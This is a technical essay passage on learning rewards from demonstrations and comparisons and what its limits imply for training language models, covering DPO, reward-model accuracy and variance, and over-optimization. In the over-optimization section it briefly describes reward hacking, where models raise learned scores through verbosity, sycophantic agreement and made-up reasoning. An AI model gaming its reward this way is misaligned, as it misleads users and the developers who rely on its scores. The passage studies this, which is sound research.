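An earlier algorithm, FILTER, places the learner only in situations from the expert's demonstrations. This wastes effort if the learner can't reach those situations. For example, a humanoid robot may practise putting a basketball through the hoop from just below the rim, but that won't help if it can't jump that high. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* proves that adding other recorded situations can help, provided they cover the ones the learner's best achievable policy visits.

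The researchers tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert took the upper corridor and earned 1.0. A block closed that corridor to the learner, which could earn at most 0.9 by taking the lower one. GUITAR practised in situations drawn from 100,000 recorded steps of a policy trained on the lower route. Over ten runs, it was the only interactive method that solved the maze, while FILTER and a method that always began at the start both failed. In a milder test, a 50-step limit kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than FILTER.

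In other tests, the learner's body differed from the expert's. For example, the researchers made a humanoid's right thigh 50% larger and changed the range of some of its joints. GUITAR learned faster than the method that always began at the start. The researchers couldn't run FILTER at all, because the learner's body could not get into the expert's positions.

GUITAR had a large advantage in these tests because its starting points came from a policy already trained for the learner's own maze or body. The tests show that good starting points help, but not how to find them. In another setup, the researchers used less than one full episode of expert data, added data from a noisier version of the expert, and did not allow resets to arbitrary situations. The added data brought no visible benefit for the humanoid.

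The blocked maze experiment also depended on a carefully chosen reward class. The researchers let the learned reward depend only on the robot's horizontal position, because the two routes differ vertically and only reaching the goal mattered. A reward that also used the vertical position could have penalized the robot for taking the only open route. The robot could discover by acting that the upper corridor was closed, but the researchers had to build into the reward class that the choice of corridor didn't matter.

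### Training against a set of rewards

Zhou and Li (2024) make a weaker assumption about the reward class in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and call a reward *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. Such a reward can differ greatly from the true one. Their method, PAGAR, keeps all the rewards under which the expert does nearly as well as the best policy, then trains a policy to minimize its largest *regret* over this set. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy in the learner's class.

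Comparing with the best available policy instead of the expert can change the choice when the expert is out of reach. In this made-up case, the learner must choose between policies P and Q:

| Candidate reward | Expert earns | P earns | Q earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| r′ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

P falls short of the expert by up to 0.8 and Q by up to 0.7, so a learner that compares itself with the expert chooses Q. But both policies do badly under r, and most of that loss is unavoidable. The largest regret is 0.1 for P and 0.5 for Q, so a learner that minimizes regret chooses P.

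Zhou and Li prove that PAGAR finds an acceptable policy if the candidate set contains a task-aligned reward and some further conditions hold. Roughly, policies that are good under one aligned reward must be good enough under the others, and some policy must have low regret under every candidate, including the misaligned ones. The two-situation problem does not meet the last condition because each model has a regret of 0.45 under one of the two rewards.

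In Zhou and Li's experiments, the method did better than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed. However, the designer must decide how far below the best policy the expert may score under a reward before the method drops that reward from the set. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it according to the results. Someone has to judge those results, which adds human feedback that the demonstrations didn't contain.

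### Changing the environment for the expert

A learner can also gain information about the reward by choosing the environment in which the *expert* acts. Suppose designers place a post box so close to a stop sign that a car must brake for both or drive past both. Even a perfect driver can't avoid a mistake, and the driver's choice shows which gap is larger, so the demonstration is equivalent to an answer to a 2-comparison.

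*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops this approach for noisy experts who follow a version of the Boltzmann model. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how consistent the expert is. Observing the expert in one environment may not be enough to identify the reward. Suppose a driver can take a muddy road or a clean detour that is two minutes longer. Let t be the reward lost per extra minute and m the reward lost by driving through the mud. With a consistency of 1, the log-odds of taking the muddy road are 2t − m. If they equal 1, the values could be t = 1 and m = 1, or t = 0.5 and m = 0. If the detour were only half a minute longer, the driver would usually take it under the first pair of values and usually take the muddy road under the second. Watching the same driver with a five-minute detour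 can show which pair is right. If the log-odds are then 4, we also know that 5t − m = 4, so t and m must both be 1.

The algorithm first cycles through the available environments until it has a reliable estimate of the reward. It then collects demonstrations where they would add the most information. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally useful reward.

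More rounds don't remove every error. A new environment may depend on a part of the reward that the available environments don't reveal, such as the cost of a toll when every road so far was free. Further demonstrations in the old environments can't correct the resulting bias in the learned reward. If the expert isn't optimal for any reward in the class, the bounds also include a term proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. A driver who minds mud only when the car is clean could cause such an error, because no fixed penalty for mud describes that preference.

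## What do these limits imply for training language models?

Not knowing the reward gaps matters more when the best language model that training could produce would still make frequent mistakes. Demonstrations are nearly enough if that model would rarely err, but if it would often err on prompts that matter, developers also need to know how bad each mistake is. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that use another AI model in place of people, so it is better evidence of how training methods behave than of what people want.

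### Which assumptions hold?

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a language model to imitate answers that experts wrote, so it learns from demonstrations. Reward models and DPO learn from comparisons. The main assumptions of the theorems fit these methods to different degrees:

| Assumption | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner must output a model from its class | Holds | Holds | Holds |
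| Experts or raters never make mistakes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The behaviour model is right | Unknown | Fails when raters disagree | Fails when raters disagree |
| The reward class contains the true reward | No explicit reward class | Unknown | Probably fails |
| The model class contains the perfect rule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Supervised fine-tuning comes close to the setting of the impossibility proof. The trained network is a single member of its class, and the demonstrations contain little information about the reward gaps between answers. For example, if the experts' answers contain neither invented sources nor clumsy sentences, they don't show how much worse an invented source is than a clumsy sentence. Any mistakes the experts make could contain some information about the gaps, but likelihood maximization doesn't use it, because it scores a model only by how probable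 it makes the experts' answers.

Joshi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is a case of the problem their weighted vote solves, with each whole answer counting as one decision. But developers maximize likelihood instead of using the vote, and the vote may produce a policy that no single network in the class can express.

Agreement with the expert doesn't show whether the class contains the perfect rule. A model that matches each token of a 200-token answer with probability 99% reproduces the whole answer only 13% of the time. If any difference could lose the full reward of 1, the loss could be as high as 0.87. But most of the model's other answers may be just as good as the expert's, and someone has to judge them to find out.

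Comparisons can supply the missing information about reward gaps if raters' mistakes follow the assumed formula. That is doubtful when developers pool answers from people who disagree. If the fitted reward is accurate, however, reinforcement learning accounts for the gaps because it raises the average reward.

### Why DPO can do worse with the same comparisons

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) separates limits on the reward model from limits on the language model. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the optimal policy, both DPO and two-stage training, which fits a reward model first, can find that policy.

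The three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues shows how the methods can differ when only the language model is too limited. The true rewards are (1, 2, 0). The language model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Reinforcement learning with the true reward lowers θ because this raises the average reward, for instance from 1 at θ = 0 to 1.03 at θ = −0.1.

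DPO instead raises θ if people mostly compare the first and third answers. At θ = 0.1, the average reward falls to 0.97. A separate reward model that could score each answer freely would learn the right rewards from the same comparisons.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a separate correction to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. AuxDPO penalizes corrections that would change the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the model. In the example, a correction is not penalized if it changes the scores of the first two answers equally. The true reward (1, 2, 0) is the sum of (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the correction can represent without penalty, and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the language model can express. The model therefore favours the second answer, whichever pairs people compare most often. The proof covers only training that keeps the model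 very close to its starting point.

In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These results fit the theory, but AuxDPO's extra parameters could also help for other reasons, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro doesn't show whether the model learned the right reward gaps.

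Two-stage training can also have a lasting error if the reward class lacks the true reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds the loss for rewards that are linear in their features. The bound for two-stage training includes twice the approximation error, which more data can't reduce. The corresponding term for DPO is no larger, and it shrinks if the language model can come close to the optimal policy. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which method does better in practice.

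### Do more accurate reward models train better language models?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards for the two answers are. How much this matters depends on how developers use the model.

In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, because the system chooses separately for each prompt and never has to weigh mistakes on one prompt against mistakes on another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

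Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that accuracy also predicts the results of best-of-N sampling in practice. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts that test skills such as mathematics, factual accuracy and following precise instructions. In most of its tests, a reward model must pick the one correct answer from four. Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average score of the answers it chose was 0.87.

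A reward model's accuracy predicted results much less well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 across nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the language model to about the same level as DPO. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model, or had been trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

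Razin and colleagues offer one explanation, based on *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the language model currently gives. If a reward model ranks three answers perfectly but scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, reinforcement learning has only a weak signal to learn from and improves the language model slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

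An experiment tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. It put all the reward models on the same scale and included one that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, with a variance of 0.11. Training with that model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward models.

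Low variance slows training. The impossibility proof is about choosing between models that make different mistakes, a problem that remains no matter how long training continues.

### Over-optimization

With enough training, a learned reward may keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers call this *over-optimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022, using a fixed reward model in place of people. As the trained policy moved away from the starting policy, the true reward first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, then declined. They found no equally simple rule for the effect of more comparison data.

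Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let K be the largest KL divergence that the developers allow, and M the number of comparisons. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and every answer suits every prompt. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

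σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}).

The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The smaller models then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. When the smallest model was trained on error-free comparisons, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward achieved. A formula based on ln M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. When the comparisons contained random errors,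 the √(ln M) formula explained about 95% to 96%.

The result is strong evidence that returns to more data diminish, at least in this setup. But the researchers used no human judgments and did not train the language model itself. They also used the true reward to find the best number of answers to choose from, which developers usually can't do.

The formula describes the effect of too little data, not the effect of a wrong reward class. In the theory, the ideal score for an answer is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimizing that score may stop raising the true reward, but it can't lower it on average. A decline must therefore have another cause, such as a reward class that doesn't include the true reward or a fitting method that gives too much weight to noisy scores.

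Length bias can be one such cause, as in the earlier example of padded answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists verbosity, sycophantic agreement and made-up reasoning among the ways that language models raise their scores without improving. The survey also reports that DPO and similar methods deteriorate when the trained model moves far from the starting model, even though these methods don't train a separate reward model.

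One test in Malik and colleagues' benchmark covers arbitrary preferences, using prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. In mid-2025, leading reward models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this test, so even they sometimes failed one of these conditions.

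### How much do large models still get wrong?

On an optimistic reading of the theory, very large models nearly match the expert on prompts like those in their training data, which would keep the loss from unknown gaps small. The results for Tulu fit this reading, since it performed about equally well when trained with reward models of quite different accuracy. But its performance was averaged over nine tests, and that average doesn't weight mistakes by how much people mind them, so it could miss a rare, serious one.

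A pessimistic reading is that even large reward models make mistakes in cases that matter. Size doesn't help if a prompt leaves out the facts that decide which answer is best, such as an allergy in a question about a medicine. Users also write new kinds of prompts, and optimization favours answers that the reward model overrates.

Razin and colleagues' experiment supports part of this. A reward model trained only on answers from an existing dataset ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was meant to train. The drop overstates the harm if the language model's pairs are harder to rank only because their answers are closer in quality, since misranking two nearly equal answers matters little.

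Both readings are compatible with the theorems, which don't determine how often the best model errs on the prompts it will receive. The optimistic reading requires this error rate to be low after deployment, which a good fit to the training data doesn't establish.

One way to test the optimistic reading against the pessimistic one would be to train two copies of a language model on the same prompts and answers, but tell only one copy how much each improvement matters. People who took no part in producing the training data would then judge both copies' answers to new prompts and rate how bad each mistake is. The difference in total reward between the copies would estimate how much reward is lost without that information. This difference should approach zero as models grow if the optimistic reading is right, but persist on unfamiliar prompts and under stronger optimization if the pessimistic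 one is right.

Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with stated amounts of money comes close to the basic comparison, and it found that knowing the amounts helped. Deciding between the two readings would require repeating the experiment across model sizes, with unfamiliar prompts and increasing amounts of optimization. The experiments by Malik and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues answer different questions, because neither varies what the learner knows about how much mistakes matter to people.

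### Which limits do the practical remedies address?

A richer reward class can reduce approximation error. Malik and colleagues' best reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.1 on their benchmark, against 72.8 for their best with 8 billion. But another developer's model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score in the table, 84.1, so size was not the only factor. A richer class also doesn't supply missing context or correct the behaviour model.

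Some developers convert numerical scores into pairs before they train a reward model. This removes errors that depend only on the prompt, but no others. Lee and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier studies. Training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning in one study, but in another, on Atari games, neither pairs nor numerical scores were consistently better.

Poor coverage can turn a small average error into a large loss. Developers can address it by collecting fresh comparisons of the language model's own answers. When Razin and colleagues used such comparisons for half of the prompts, the reward model's accuracy on the language model's answers rose from 59% to 64%, and its accuracy on the existing dataset stayed at 76%. Using them for every prompt raised accuracy on the language model's answers to 66% but lowered accuracy on the existing dataset to 63%. Developers have to keep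 collecting comparisons during training because the language model's answers change.

DPO can go wrong even with good coverage, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where the starting model gives all three answers equally often.

Keeping the trained model close to a reference policy, usually the starting model, limits the damage from a wrong reward. Suppose the learned reward's errors on the reference model's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The same argument that limits gains to σ√(2K) then limits the average error on the trained model's answers to 0.1 × √(2K), which is 0.2 for K = 2 and 0.4 for K = 8.

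The guarantee is weaker if a few rare answers have very large errors. With K = 4.6, a model can always give an answer it originally gave only 1% of the time. A tight limit on K also prevents large improvements, and it doesn't give the learner information about which of two mistakes is worse.

Ensembles and pessimism address uncertainty from limited data. An ensemble trains several reward models, and a pessimistic learner uses a low estimate of each answer's reward, such as the lowest score in the ensemble. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier work found that such methods can reduce over-optimization. They also cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a pessimistic learner can succeed where one that uses the most likely reward fails, provided the data cover the right answers.

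Pessimism helps less when all the candidate rewards share the same error. In the earlier length example, even the lowest plausible weight on length after 100,000 comparisons, about 0.97, gives a wrong answer a reward 4.85 higher than a correct one if the wrong answer is five units longer. The reward models in an ensemble would give similar scores, which would make the mistake look safe.

Rubrics can address the unknown gaps directly. A rubric replaces an overall judgment with a list of criteria, and its weights can specify how bad each kind of mistake is. It covers only the mistakes on the list, so a missing criterion does the same harm as a missing feature. Someone also has to choose the weights, and the person or model that applies the rubric may apply it incorrectly. Malik and colleagues had a language model apply rubrics to the safety answers in their benchmark, but they also checked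 every example by hand.

*Verifiable rewards* come from a program that checks answers, such as a test for computer code. The learner can use them to check whether its own answers are correct, which it can't do with demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible answers is finite, any class that is learnable from verifiable rewards when it contains the truth is also learnable from them when it doesn't. This comparison uses their measure of error, which counts all mistakes equally.

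The theorem's bound on the number of examples such learning needs grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, because a learner that guesses at random seldom tests the right one. When the answers are long texts, that number is enormous, so a language model has to start with some ability to produce correct answers. A model that rarely succeeds also has low reward variance, which gives training very little signal. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance is 0.25 if the model solves a task half the time, but about 0.001 if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

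A verdict of right or wrong also doesn't measure how bad a wrong answer is. For code, a failed test may mean a misplaced comma in a report or the loss of a customer's data, and a pass-or-fail score is the same for both. In the two-situation problem, a proper learner with such verdicts therefore faces the same limit as one with demonstrations. A checker removes this limit if all mistakes are equally bad, or if its score also measures how much each mistake matters.
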